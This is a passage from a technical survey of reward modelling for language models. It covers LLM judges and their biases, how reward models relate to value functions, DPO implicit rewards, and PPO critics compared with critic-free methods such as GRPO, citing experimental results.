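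A developer can also run every comparison in both orders and drop contradictory results, as Raychev and colleagues did when training policies. This doubles the number of comparisons. Pointwise judges avoid order effects because they read one response at a time.

Self-preference, a bias towards text that resembles the judge's own, is harder to measure. A judge may favour its own answers because they are better, so a fair test needs an independent standard such as human ratings. Without one, a developer can at best know in which direction the bias would shift the results. Anugraha and colleagues evaluated their trained policies by having GPT-4.1 mini compare the policies' answers with its own, which were always placed first. Any bias towards the first answer or towards its own style would therefore have made the policies look worse.

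Scorers that learn from a biased judge can also pick up the bias, as Skywork's earlier scorer may have done from GPT-4.

### Judges as a source of rewards

A model that ranks responses well does not necessarily provide good rewards for training. In the *RRC* experiments, Wang and colleagues trained a single-number scorer and a generative judge on the same 40,500 preference pairs. The judge was much better at ranking, but using the probability of its verdict as the reward produced only slightly better policies than using the scorer.

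They then replaced the judge's numeric scores with pairwise comparisons. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of responses, the judge compares every pair, and each response's reward is proportional to its number of wins. This is a Borda count over the policy's own responses, using one model's verdicts instead of many people's. Comparing m responses with each other takes m(m − 1)/2 judgements. To reduce this number for large groups, the team also tried comparing each response with a few fixed "anchor" responses from a reference policy.

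| Reward for training the policy | AlpacaEval 2 | MATH problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4% | 38.8% |
| Single-number scorer | 33.2% | 42.0% |
| Probability of the judge's verdict | 35.8% | 41.2% |
| Wins within the group | 38.7% | 46.4% |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4% | 47.8% |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes each | 41.3% | 48.6% |

AlpacaEval 2 also uses a language model as its judge, so part of that gain could come from preferences that the two judges share. The MATH results don't have this problem because the answers can be checked. The comparison with the single-number scorer doesn't fully isolate the effect of writing a judgement first, because the judge also learned from the raters' written explanations.

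The story-writing experiment by Raychev and colleagues casts doubt on the value of reasoning before scoring. Judges that reasoned first were more accurate at every size, but in seven of eight matched settings, the policy reached a higher peak rating when trained with a judge that answered immediately. The average gap was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons.

Those ratings came from a 32-billion-parameter reference judge, which also answered immediately and belonged to the same model family. When the team had a different judge from that family compare a small sample of the stories, it favoured the policies trained with immediate-answer judges in only 42 of 80 cases, about half. The immediate-answer and reasoning judges had also been trained by different methods. The result therefore shows that a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs can be a poor guide to how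 well it works in training, but not that reasoning makes a judge worse.

### Comparison with single-number scorers

Lambert's textbook says that generative judges tend to trail other reward models on tests. In the results that Chen and colleagues published in May 2025, this was true of some tests but not others:

| Benchmark | Best single-number scorer (70 billion parameters) | RM-R1 (32 billion parameters) |
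|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 95.1% | 90.9% |
| RM-Bench | 70.9% | 83.9% |
| RMB | 70.5% | 69.8% |

Smaller judges did worse. The two 7-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1 averaged 69.2% and 73.9%, while an 8-billion-parameter scorer from Skywork averaged 77.5%. Skywork's later scorers were even stronger.

Writing a judgement does not always help, even on questions with definite answers. DeepSeek trained a Bradley–Terry scorer from the same starting model as its judge, on compatible data. The scorer was more accurate than the judge on questions with checkable answers (66.7% against 59.8%), but the judge scored higher on RMB (69.0% against 57.9%). RM-R1 may have done better at mathematics because it solves each problem before assessing the responses, while DeepSeek's judge writes principles and critiques.

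By 2026, the textbook's remark no longer holds as a general rule. In the *RRC* experiments, the generative judge clearly outperformed a single-number scorer of the same size, and the best scorer on Personalized RewardBench was Gemini 3 Flash, a general language model. Liu, Xu and colleagues find that generative models typically do better than single-number scorers built on the same base model in some reasoning tasks, especially when choosing among several responses.

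Writing a judgement before scoring takes more computing time. A single-number scorer produces eight scores for eight responses, while comparing every pair of those responses in both orders, with eight votes per ordering, takes 28 × 2 × 8 = 448 written judgements. For high-volume use, Liu, Xu and colleagues suggest in their survey using lightweight scorers or a cascade, in which a model that needs little computation handles most cases and passes the rest to one that needs more.

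Limiting the length of each judgement saves time but creates another source of error. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a judge that reasons about two responses, scores both and ranks them. With a limit of 4,096 tokens per judgement, its accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 88.3% to 83.7%, because some judgements were cut off before the verdict.

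## How reward models relate to value functions

Reward models and value functions both turn text into a number, and developers can build both by adding the same small layer to the same language model. Whether the two numbers mean the same thing depends on how much of the response is unwritten and which policy will write the rest.

### When one response ends the episode

In the bandit description, nothing follows the response, so its action value is simply its reward:

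Q(x, y) = r(x, y)

V(x) = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y), summed over all responses y

An action value normally depends on the policy that makes the later choices. Here there are no later choices, so Q is the same for every policy. V(x) still depends on the policy because it averages over that policy's responses.

A reward model trained on preference pairs matches Q only up to an offset, because the pairs don't determine the constant c(x) for each prompt. V(x) is also a constant for each prompt, so

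r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = Q(x, y₁) − Q(x, y₂) = A(x, y₁) − A(x, y₂)

Preferences between responses to the same prompt therefore fit an action value and an advantage equally well.

### When the response is unfinished

If each token is a separate choice, the reward arrives with the last token, and only that token's action value equals r(x, y). Any earlier token brings no reward and leads to exactly one new prefix, so its action value is the state value of that prefix:

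Q(s, a) = V(s followed by a)

*OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Gao and Wang, 2023) describes a reward as a judgement of the text already written and a value as a forecast that includes the text still to come. The value of a half-written proof therefore depends on which policy will finish it, while a complete proof gets the same reward whichever policy wrote it.

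The table compares the main kinds of scorer, and its last column lists the quantity each one is trained to predict. Any learned scorer's accuracy also depends on which policies generated its training examples.

| Scorer | Input | Target | Training data | Does the target depend on a policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Prompt and complete response | Score whose differences predict raters' choices | Preference pairs | No, apart from the effect of the comparison pool when raters disagree |
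| Generative reward model | Prompt and one or more responses | Correct verdict or rating | Labelled pairs or example judgements | No |
| Outcome reward model | Prompt and solution, often at every token | Probability that the final answer is correct | Solutions labelled right or wrong | Yes for a prefix, no for a finished solution |
| Process reward model, steps labelled by people or a judge | Prompt and steps so far | Whether the step is correct | Step labels | No |
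| Process reward model, steps labelled by rollouts | Prompt and steps so far | Chance of finishing correctly | Results of rollouts from each step | Yes |
| State-value function | Prompt or prefix | Expected final reward | Rollouts and their rewards | Yes |
| Implicit score from direct preference optimisation | Prompt and response, token by token | Reward minus the best achievable value for the prompt | Preference pairs | Yes, on the starting policy |

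The two kinds of process reward model often have the same architecture and loss, so you can't tell from the name which quantity a scorer predicts. Lambert recommends calling any scorer with a loss on each step a process reward model, even if the labels came from rollouts. But a scorer trained on the share of successful rollouts is a value function in terms of what it predicts. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) explicitly writes these labels as functions of the policy π that completes the solution.

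The term "outcome reward model" is also ambiguous. Lambert traces much of the confusion to a few papers that trained on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. This produces a Bradley–Terry reward model, whose scores have an unknown offset for each prompt and so are not probabilities of being correct.

### Outcome reward models as value functions

Lambert's textbook distinguishes outcome reward models from value functions, although both can output a number at every token. It says outcome models learn from fixed labels, which a checker or dataset supplies and the developer copies to every token. Value functions predict the remaining reward and usually learn from rollouts of the current policy, so their targets change as the policy changes. Developers use outcome models to score finished answers and value functions to compute advantages during reinforcement learning.

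The differences in data and use are real, but the targets can be identical. Suppose that n training solutions begin with the same prefix s, and k of them end in the correct answer. A prediction p at that prefix contributes

−[k log p + (n − k) log(1 − p)]

to the cross-entropy loss. The derivative is zero when k/p = (n − k)/(1 − p), which gives p = k/n. If 13 of 20 solutions succeed, for example, the average loss is 0.647 at p = 0.65, compared with 0.693 at p = 0.5 and 0.708 at p = 0.8.

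With enough solutions, k/n approaches the probability of success from s under the policy that wrote them. If the only reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, this probability equals the expected final reward. An outcome model that minimises its loss at every prefix is therefore the value function of the policy that wrote its training solutions. Yu and colleagues proved this for squared error, which has the same minimum. Cobbe and colleagues had already noted in 2021 that their token-level scorer could be viewed as a value function.

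Lambert illustrates the distinction with a reward of 1 for every correct token. The outcome model would then predict whether the current token is correct, while the value function would predict how many correct tokens remain. But the labels used to train outcome models are 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. When the only reward comes at the end, the remaining reward at any point equals that label. Lambert notes that the two kinds of model become closer when the discount factor is 1.

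Newer work uses the two names for the same network. *KARL* (2026), which trains agents to answer questions by searching document collections, trains a "value model" with cross-entropy to predict the final outcome at every token the policy wrote. It uses this model to choose between possible next steps and, as an "outcome reward model", to score complete attempts. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) trains its value model by labelling every token of 2.5 million reasoning traces with the final outcome, and notes that earlier work trained outcome reward models with a similar objective.

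The equivalence holds for an ideal model with unlimited data. In practice, most long prefixes occur only once in the training set, with a single label of 0 or 1, so the network has to estimate the average from similar prefixes. Filtering the data also changes the target. If a developer keeps equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to each problem, the best prediction before the first token is 0.5 for every problem, regardless of difficulty. If several policies generated the solutions, the prediction averages over them, with more weight on those that reach the prefix more often.

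An outcome model's predictions for prefixes also become outdated when the policy improves, because the new policy may recover from mistakes that the old one didn't. The answer in a finished solution is right or wrong regardless of the policy, so a prediction of 0.8 for a finished solution reflects the model's uncertainty about the solution rather than about how the policy will continue.

### Using values as step rewards

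An outcome model can supply a value for every prefix, and these values can be used to reward each step. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that if each step is rewarded with its action value, the policy with the highest total reward may not be the best policy for the original task. It also proves that rewarding each step with its advantage avoids this problem, whichever policy the advantage refers to.

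For text, the reason can be seen by adding up the rewards. A step's advantage is the value after it minus the value before it, so over a whole response the intermediate values cancel:

A₁ + A₂ + … + A_T = r(x, y) − V(x)

V(x) is the same for every response to the prompt, so the total ranks responses exactly as the original reward does. Action values don't cancel when added up. If a policy can always reach the right answer, every step has an action value of 1, so a ten-step solution gets five times as much reward as a two-step one, and training encourages padding. This may explain why the policy learned only to rephrase the question when Setlur and colleagues rewarded each step according to a strong prover's chance of success.

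### Preferences based on regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that human preferences may already measure something closer to an advantage than to a reward.

Researchers who collect comparisons of short clips, as Christiano and colleagues did, usually assume that people prefer the clip with the higher partial return, the sum of the rewards within the clip. But a clip usually stops in the middle of a task, and people may also consider whether it leaves the robot in a good position.

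The alternative is that people judge a clip by its regret, or how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour:

regret = V*(start) − [rewards in the clip + V*(end)]

Here V* is the expected return under the best possible policy. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and the goal is five steps away, so V*(start) = −5. A clip of two steps towards the goal and a clip of two steps away from it both have a partial return of −2. The first ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The partial-return model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time, while the regret model predicts that they will choose the first 98% of the time.

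In earlier work, which Knox and colleagues cite, the regret model fitted a dataset of human preferences better than the partial-return model did.

The regret of a clip is the negative sum of its optimal advantages, where A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s). Preference training fits a function whose sum over each clip predicts people's choices, and the loss does not require that function to be a reward. If people choose by regret, training learns A*, and a developer who uses it as a reward is mistaking an advantage function for a reward function.

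Mistaking the optimal advantage, A*, for a reward can be harmless. The best action in any state has an optimal advantage of zero, and every other action has a negative one. A policy that maximises total advantage therefore always takes the best action, whatever the discount factor. Using A* as the reward also makes learning easier, because the immediate reward shows which action is best.

A learned approximation is less safe because its scores can be off by a constant at every step. This error doesn't change the predicted preferences between clips of equal length, but it can change the best policy when tasks vary in length. If every step scores 0.1 too high, a policy can collect unlimited reward by walking in circles. A policy may do better by ending the task early if every step scores too low.

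Knox and colleagues tested this in 90 small gridworlds, simulated tasks where an agent moves between squares. They compared two ways of using the learned function. One took the action with the highest score in each state, and the other treated the scores as rewards and maximised their total. Performance differed in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of these, the researchers could predict which approach would do better based on whether the best policy ends the task and whether the agent could gain reward by going around a loop. In the other two, both approaches were close to optimal.

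When the training clips included zero-reward steps after the end of a task, the highest score in each state moved closer to zero, but not all the way. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, also learned faster from the learned function than from the true reward. But all the preferences in these experiments were artificial and followed the regret model, so the experiments show what happens if people choose by regret, not how often they do.

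### What regret means for language models

In a conversation with many turns, the bandit description is equivalent to a discount factor of 0 between turns, so later replies have no weight. Knox and colleagues point out that developers gave no reason for this choice.

If a reply's score is its optimal advantage, as in the regret model, it already includes the reply's effect on later turns, so choosing the highest-scoring reply is the right policy. The developer can run the same code, and only the interpretation of the score changes. For example, a user who asks how long to boil an egg might get the reply "Soft or firm?" Judged alone, this reply is useless because it gives no cooking time. A rater who considers how the conversation would continue might prefer it to a guess.

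For language models, this argument is an interpretation, not an experimental result. It makes no difference when the response ends the task, because two responses to the same prompt have the same starting value and nothing follows either of them, so the difference in regret equals the difference in reward. In a longer conversation, comparing replies to the same prompt still can't distinguish an optimal advantage from an optimal action value, because the two differ only by a constant for that prompt. The important question is whether raters take later turns into account.

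There is some reason to doubt that raters can reliably predict how later turns will go. The regret model also requires them to imagine the best possible continuation, while the actual policy may handle the next turn badly. The InstructGPT team dropped its question about potential harm because it required too much speculation of this kind. Developers can measure what happens in later turns instead of relying on raters' forecasts.

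### The implicit score in direct preference optimisation

A policy trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO) can also serve as a scorer. The derivation begins with the optimal policy under a KL penalty:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Many papers call the starting policy, π₀, the reference policy and write it π_ref. Z(x) is the average of exp(r(x, y)/β) over that policy's responses. Taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives

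β log [π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] = r(x, y) − V*(x)

where V*(x) = β log Z(x). The asterisk now refers to the best policy under the KL penalty. V*(x) is the highest average reward, after the penalty, that any policy can reach. The left side is therefore an advantage measured against the best achievable value. In the egg example with β = 0.5, V* is 0.54 and the three responses score −0.34, 0.06 and 0.36.

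DPO uses this equation in reverse. It treats the policy being trained, π, as the optimal policy and puts the left side into the Bradley–Terry loss. V*(x) is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels, leaving

loss = −log σ(β log [π(y_chosen | x) / π₀(y_chosen | x)] − β log [π(y_rejected | x) / π₀(y_rejected | x)])

Training needs only the probabilities that the two policies assign to each response. Afterwards, a developer can score any response with β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], usually called the implicit reward. The formula works for any two language models with the same vocabulary, since every policy is optimal for the reward defined by its own probabilities, but whether that reward reflects quality depends on the training.

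The implicit score also has a different zero point from an ordinary advantage. Its average over the starting policy's responses is minus β times a KL divergence, so it is negative whenever training has changed the policy. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) uses this to explain why DPO often makes even the chosen responses less likely. Developers commonly fine-tune the starting policy on the chosen responses first, which makes them typical of that policy, so their average score has to fall during DPO. A negative implicit score therefore doesn't mean that a response is bad.

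*KARL* uses the same equation when rewards are available directly. For each prompt, it samples a group of responses from the starting policy, estimates V*(x) from their rewards, and trains the policy so that β log [π/π₀] is as close as possible to each response's reward minus that estimate. For example, with β = 0.5 and two correct responses out of eight, the estimate is 0.48, so the target is 0.52 for each correct response and −0.48 for each wrong one. In practice, *KARL* uses different values of β for the estimate and the policy.

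### Reading the implicit score token by token

The logarithm of a response's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities, so the implicit score also splits into one term per token. Rafailov and colleagues show what each term measures. In the token-level process, the optimal policy satisfies

β log π*(a | s) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

Here they count the part of the KL penalty that depends on π₀ as part of the reward, which gives

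Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log π₀(a | s) + V*(s′)

where s′ is the prefix after adding token a, and V* is zero once the response has ended. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

β log [π*(a | s) / π₀(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

A token's score is thus its immediate reward plus the change in the best achievable value. When we sum the scores over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel and the total is again r(x, y) − V*(x). In the egg example, "Boil" scores −0.15 and the later "a" scores −0.19, which add up to the vague answer's −0.34.

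The paper's subtitle calls a language model "secretly a Q-function" because the numbers it converts into token probabilities can be read as optimal action values, up to a constant for each prefix. The derivation assumes that both responses in a pair start from the same prompt and are complete.

Preference pairs don't determine a unique reward for each token. Moving reward from one token to the next leaves each response's total unchanged, so the predicted preferences stay the same. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the implicit score can represent any set of token rewards up to shifts of this kind. A low token score doesn't mean that a rater disliked that word; it means that the token reduced the best policy's expected reward.

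The direct evidence that DPO learns useful token scores is mostly illustrative. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, then altered a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. The token scores changed markedly at both errors but little elsewhere.

They also used the trained policy for beam search. In their theory, this is equivalent to searching with the reward and its optimal value function. Keeping five unfinished summaries at each step raised the win rate against the human-preferred summaries by 10–15%, as judged by GPT-4. Larger searches produced much longer summaries and lower win rates, a sign of overoptimisation.

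In *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model with DPO and used it to score every token in a larger dataset. They trained other policies on only 30% of the tokens, the highest-scoring ones in chosen responses and the lowest-scoring ones in rejected responses. This worked better than competing methods on five policies, some many times larger than the scoring model. This result suggests that the token scores contain useful information, but the method also changed the training loss, which may explain part of the gain.

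### How well implicit scores generalise

By 2024, several papers, including *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), had found that implicit scores ranked unfamiliar responses less accurately than ordinary reward models did. Razin, Lin and colleagues investigated the cause in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025). They trained both kinds of scorer from the same six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same pairs and loss. The table shows average ranking accuracy.

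| Training pairs | Test pairs | Reward model | Implicit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Same dataset, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

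The implicit scores degraded most when the wording changed but the content stayed similar. When the model was trained on one mathematics dataset, its scores on another were barely more accurate than chance.

In a smaller experiment that showed the problem more clearly, Razin and colleagues trained scorers to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed, using four phrasings of each. On new phrasings, the reward models were right every time, but the implicit scores were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had pushed the scores of reworded responses in the wrong direction.

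This can happen because a policy's next-token probabilities must sum to 1. If training makes "Yes" more likely as the first word, it may make "Sure" less likely, even though both express agreement. Likewise, making "No" less likely can make other ways to disagree more likely. A reward model computes its score from the hidden state, which tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings, so raising the score of one phrasing usually raises the scores of others. In a simplified setting with fixed hidden states and one-token responses, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit score does no better than chance on tokens that weren't in the training data, whereas a reward model can still rank them correctly.

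Another explanation was that implicit scorers have a harder task because the same network must also learn to write good responses. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit scores distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy, compared with 98.0% for the reward models, even though the policies produced no correct routes. This is possible because a policy can give a correct response a much higher probability than it did before training and still almost never write it.

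Token sensitivity doesn't explain every result in the table. After training on general chat, the implicit scores were about ten percentage points more accurate than the reward models on mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for future work. They also find that reward models separate responses by larger margins, which makes reinforcement learning easier. Ranking accuracy alone is therefore not enough to judge which scorer is more useful for training.

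Ordinary reward models also do better on a newer benchmark, but the comparison is less controlled. *RMGAP* (2026) tests how well scorers handle diverse preferences. The implicit score of an 8-billion-parameter DPO model averaged 55.4% on it, while two reward models of the same size from Skywork's second series averaged 68.0% and 70.0%. The models learned from different data, so the gap may be due as much to Skywork's large, carefully checked dataset as to the type of score. The implicit score also takes more computation, because it requires running both the trained policy and the starting policy on every response.

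## Value functions as critics in reinforcement learning

A critic is a value function trained alongside a policy to judge the policy's choices. The reward for a response arrives only at the end, and a long response can contain thousands of tokens, most of which make little difference to the result. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which tokens mattered. A critic predicts the final reward at every token, so a rise or fall in its prediction can show where the response improved or went wrong.

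### How PPO trains a critic

PPO trains two networks, the policy and the critic. The critic usually starts as a copy of the initial policy or the reward model and outputs one number at each token. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The policy writes a batch of responses, and a reward model or answer checker scores each one.
2. The critic predicts a value for every prefix of every response.
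3. A program combines the values and rewards into an advantage for each token.
4. An update to the policy makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely.
5. An update to the critic moves its predictions closer to the rewards.

The policy update has a limit. Let ρ be a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the response was sampled. PPO maximises the average over tokens of

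min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" keeps ρ between the two bounds. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage brings no further gain once its probability has risen by 20%.

The simplest way to train the critic is to use the final reward, R, as the target at every token:

critic loss = average over tokens of (V(s) − R)²

An outcome reward model can have the same target, but a critic has to keep up with a policy that changes after every batch.

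### From values to advantages

One way to compute a token's advantage is R − V(s), the final reward minus the value predicted just before the token. Subtracting the prediction doesn't change the average policy update, even if the prediction is wrong. The prediction is the same whichever token comes next, and the probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to 1, so the effects of subtracting it cancel out on average. But an accurate prediction makes the updates less noisy.

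The critic can also judge a token by how much the value changes. The temporal difference at token t is

δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The reward rₜ is zero except at the last token, where it equals R, and the value after that token is zero. Using the next prediction in place of the eventual reward is called bootstrapping.

Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) combines the two approaches. With a discount factor of 1, the formula is

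Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

up to the end of the response, where λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, only the first term remains, so the advantage is the temporal difference. At λ = 1, the intermediate values cancel and leave R − V(sₜ).

Suppose a solution has four steps, each of which we treat as a single token, and receives a reward of 1 for ending in the correct answer. The last three columns show each step's advantage.

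| Step | Value before | Value after | λ = 0 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the problem | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| Makes a mistake | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.31 | 0.4 |
| Corrects the mistake | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.8 |
| Gives the answer | 0.9 | (ends) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At λ = 1, the mistake gets a positive advantage because this response happened to recover. If the critic is right, 20% of responses recover after the mistake and 80% fail. The mistake's advantage is 0.4 when the response recovers and −0.6 when it fails. Over many responses, the average is −0.4, the same as the λ = 0 estimate from a single response.

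The low-noise estimate is accurate only if the critic is. If the critic wrongly predicted 0.8 after the mistake, the mistake's advantage at λ = 0 would be 0.2, and sampling more responses would not correct it. This error would not change the advantage at λ = 1, which doesn't depend on later predictions. Lowering λ therefore reduces variance but adds bias from the critic's errors.

Many programs also use λ to compute the critic's target, which is Aₜ plus the critic's earlier prediction. When λ is below 1, the critic learns partly from its own earlier predictions.

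### Why developers dropped critics

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) calculate in *VinePPO* that training a 7-billion-parameter critic takes 112 GB of GPU memory, which doubles PPO's memory use.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which removes the critic. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. This is the response's reward minus the mean reward of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation. The group mean estimates the value of the prompt, but GRPO does not estimate the value of any later point in the response. In the four-step solution above, the mistake and its correction would get the same advantage.

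The group mean is also a rough estimate. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) calculates a standard error of 0.19 for a prompt that the policy gets right half the time, when the estimate for each of eight responses comes from the other seven. Doubling the group to 16 reduces the standard error to 0.13 but halves the number of different prompts in a batch of the same size.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes the reasoning model that made GRPO popular, gives the resources needed for a second large model as one reason for avoiding PPO, and says that long chains of reasoning make the difficulties worse. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) summarises the concern that long reasoning has so many possible partial solutions that their values may be hard to learn, and that an early mistake doesn't determine the outcome because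 the model may later abandon a wrong idea.

The *DeepSeek-R1* paper also reports that PPO with λ = 0.95, a common default, did considerably worse than GRPO on mathematics problems. This is weak evidence against critics in general. At λ = 0.95, the final reward has a weight of only 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.006 at a token 100 places before the end, so in a long response the training signal for most tokens comes almost entirely from the critic's predictions. Venkatraman and colleagues note that the paper compared only λ = 0.95 and λ = 1, and so did not test the narrow range just below 1.

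### How accurate ordinary critics are

Kazemnejad and colleagues measured a PPO critic's errors while training a 7-billion-parameter model on MATH problems. They estimated the true value of each reasoning step by sampling 256 rollouts from it. At the start of training, few of the critic's predictions were within 0.05 of this estimate, and the share rose to only about 65%. For most of training, the critic was little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps sampled from the same point.

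Even the 65% figure probably overstates how well the critic predicts. Averages of just nine rollouts were within 0.05 of the true value 70% to 90% of the time, which would be impossible if many values were near 0.5. So most steps must have led almost always to success or almost always to failure, and these are the easiest cases to predict.

This critic nevertheless looked well trained by the usual measure, explained variance, which is the share of the variation in rewards that the predictions account for. It was between 0.7 and 0.9 across the experiments. A critic can score well on this measure if its predictions reflect which problems are easy and which responses are going well overall. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) identifies the same pattern and calls it "value flattening": critics capture differences between responses but not changes in value within one response.

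VinePPO, a method from Kazemnejad and colleagues, replaces the critic with rollouts. The policy finishes the response nine times from each step, much as Math-Shepherd does to label steps, and the change in average reward is used as the advantage. With a 7-billion-parameter model, each training iteration took up to twice as long as with PPO, but VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the total time. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model, it did so in a third of the time. VinePPO also beat GRPO on MATH and GSM8K, so the results suggest that better credit assignment helps and that ordinary critics are the weak point.

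The solutions in these experiments were fairly short. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, notes that the method needs more extra completions when it estimates values at more points.

By 2026, methods without a critic had become the default for language models, according to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026).

### Repairing the critic

*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) traces PPO's failure on long reasoning to two common practices. The first is starting the critic as a copy of a reward model. A reward model learns to score only complete responses, and it tends to score less complete text lower. The critic's predictions therefore rise along the response even when the reasoning isn't improving, which gives early tokens advantages that are too high. In experiments at ByteDance, this pushed the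 policy towards short answers, and its reasoning collapsed soon after training began.

The team fixed this by training the critic before the policy. They froze the policy, sampled responses from it and trained the critic to predict the final rewards. Training the critic for about 100 steps worked better than 50 or 150.

The other habit is to use λ = 0.95 for the critic's targets, which keeps the final reward from reaching the early tokens. The team used λ = 1 for the critic and kept a lower value for the policy. The table shows accuracy on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, with responses limited to about 8,000 tokens.

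| Method | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% |
| PPO with a pretrained critic | 29.4% |
| PPO with a pretrained critic and separate λ (VC-PPO) | 41.9% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |

With twice the length limit, VC-PPO reached 48.8% and GRPO reached 38.9%. The methods scored within a percentage point of each other on two tests further from the training data, one of science questions and one of programming contests.

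A fixed λ still treats short and long responses differently. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, set it according to the response's length, l:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

With the chosen α = 0.05, λ is 0.8 for a response of 100 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. In both cases the advantage mostly reflects changes in value over roughly the next 5% of the response.

VAPO raised the AIME 2024 score of a 32-billion-parameter model to 60, compared with 5 for ordinary PPO and 50 for DAPO, which has no critic. The score fell to 11 without critic pretraining, to 33 when the critic and policy used the same λ, and to 45 without the length adjustment, so these repairs matter. But the 10-point lead over DAPO doesn't isolate the critic's effect, because VAPO also borrowed techniques from DAPO, sampled 16 responses per prompt as group methods do, and gave the policy extra training on its correct answers.

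*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) tested further repairs one at a time on 1,460 problems that a small model could already solve. A sound method should reach a nearly perfect score on such problems, but PPO's reward collapsed even at λ = 1. Replacing PPO's limit on the ratio of probabilities with a limit on their difference prevented the collapse, so part of the instability came from the policy update and not from the critic.

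Other problems did come from the critic. Its output layer was unbounded, and at λ = 0.99 its predictions went far outside the possible range of 0 to 1. Restricting the output to that range made training stable. When the critic's targets included its own past predictions, explained variance approached 1 even though the policy's training remained unstable, because the critic had mostly learned to match those predictions.

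On about 40,300 mathematics problems, the method with the repaired critic sampled one response per prompt and outperformed a group method that sampled 16. Both methods sampled the same total number of responses, so the critic-based method could cover 16 times as many prompts in each batch.

*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) has the critic write text before it predicts a value. These critics improved more with model size than ordinary critics did, and in the long run they trained better policies.

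### Giving the critic extra information

A developer uses the critic only during training, so the critic can have information that the policy doesn't. Venkatraman and colleagues, at Mistral AI, tested this on Sudoku. The policy filled in one cell per turn, while the critic could also see the solved grid. Training with this critic gave better results than using the group mean, while training with an ordinary critic, which has to solve much of the puzzle to judge whether a move was right, gave worse results.

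For tasks with no reference solution, the critic can take as input the policy's other responses to the same prompt, along with their rewards. In one experiment on predicting a program's inputs or outputs, a critic given three other responses did better than the group mean, while the ordinary critic did slightly worse than the mean.

They also proposed a safer way to introduce an ordinary critic, called Tether, which mixes the two baselines:

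baseline = (1 − w) × mean reward of the other responses + w × V(s)

The weight w starts at zero and rises only if the critic helps predict rewards in earlier batches. Tether beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks. It beat the group mean on two, matched it on one and did worse on Sudoku.

### In-Context Value Learning

*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong et al., 2026) applies the idea at a larger scale and relies much more heavily on the critic. The critic takes as input up to 32 rollouts from the same prompt, along with their rewards, and predicts a value at each token of the rollout it is evaluating. The other rollouts show what a correct answer looks like and how the policy tends to succeed or fail. Their average reward already estimates the prompt's value, so the critic mainly has to predict how each partial solution compares with the others.

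The UC Berkeley team built the critic from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. They sampled 32 rollouts for each problem in three mathematics datasets and labelled each rollout right or wrong. They then trained the critic with a cross-entropy loss to predict these labels at every token, without seeing the label of the rollout it was judging.

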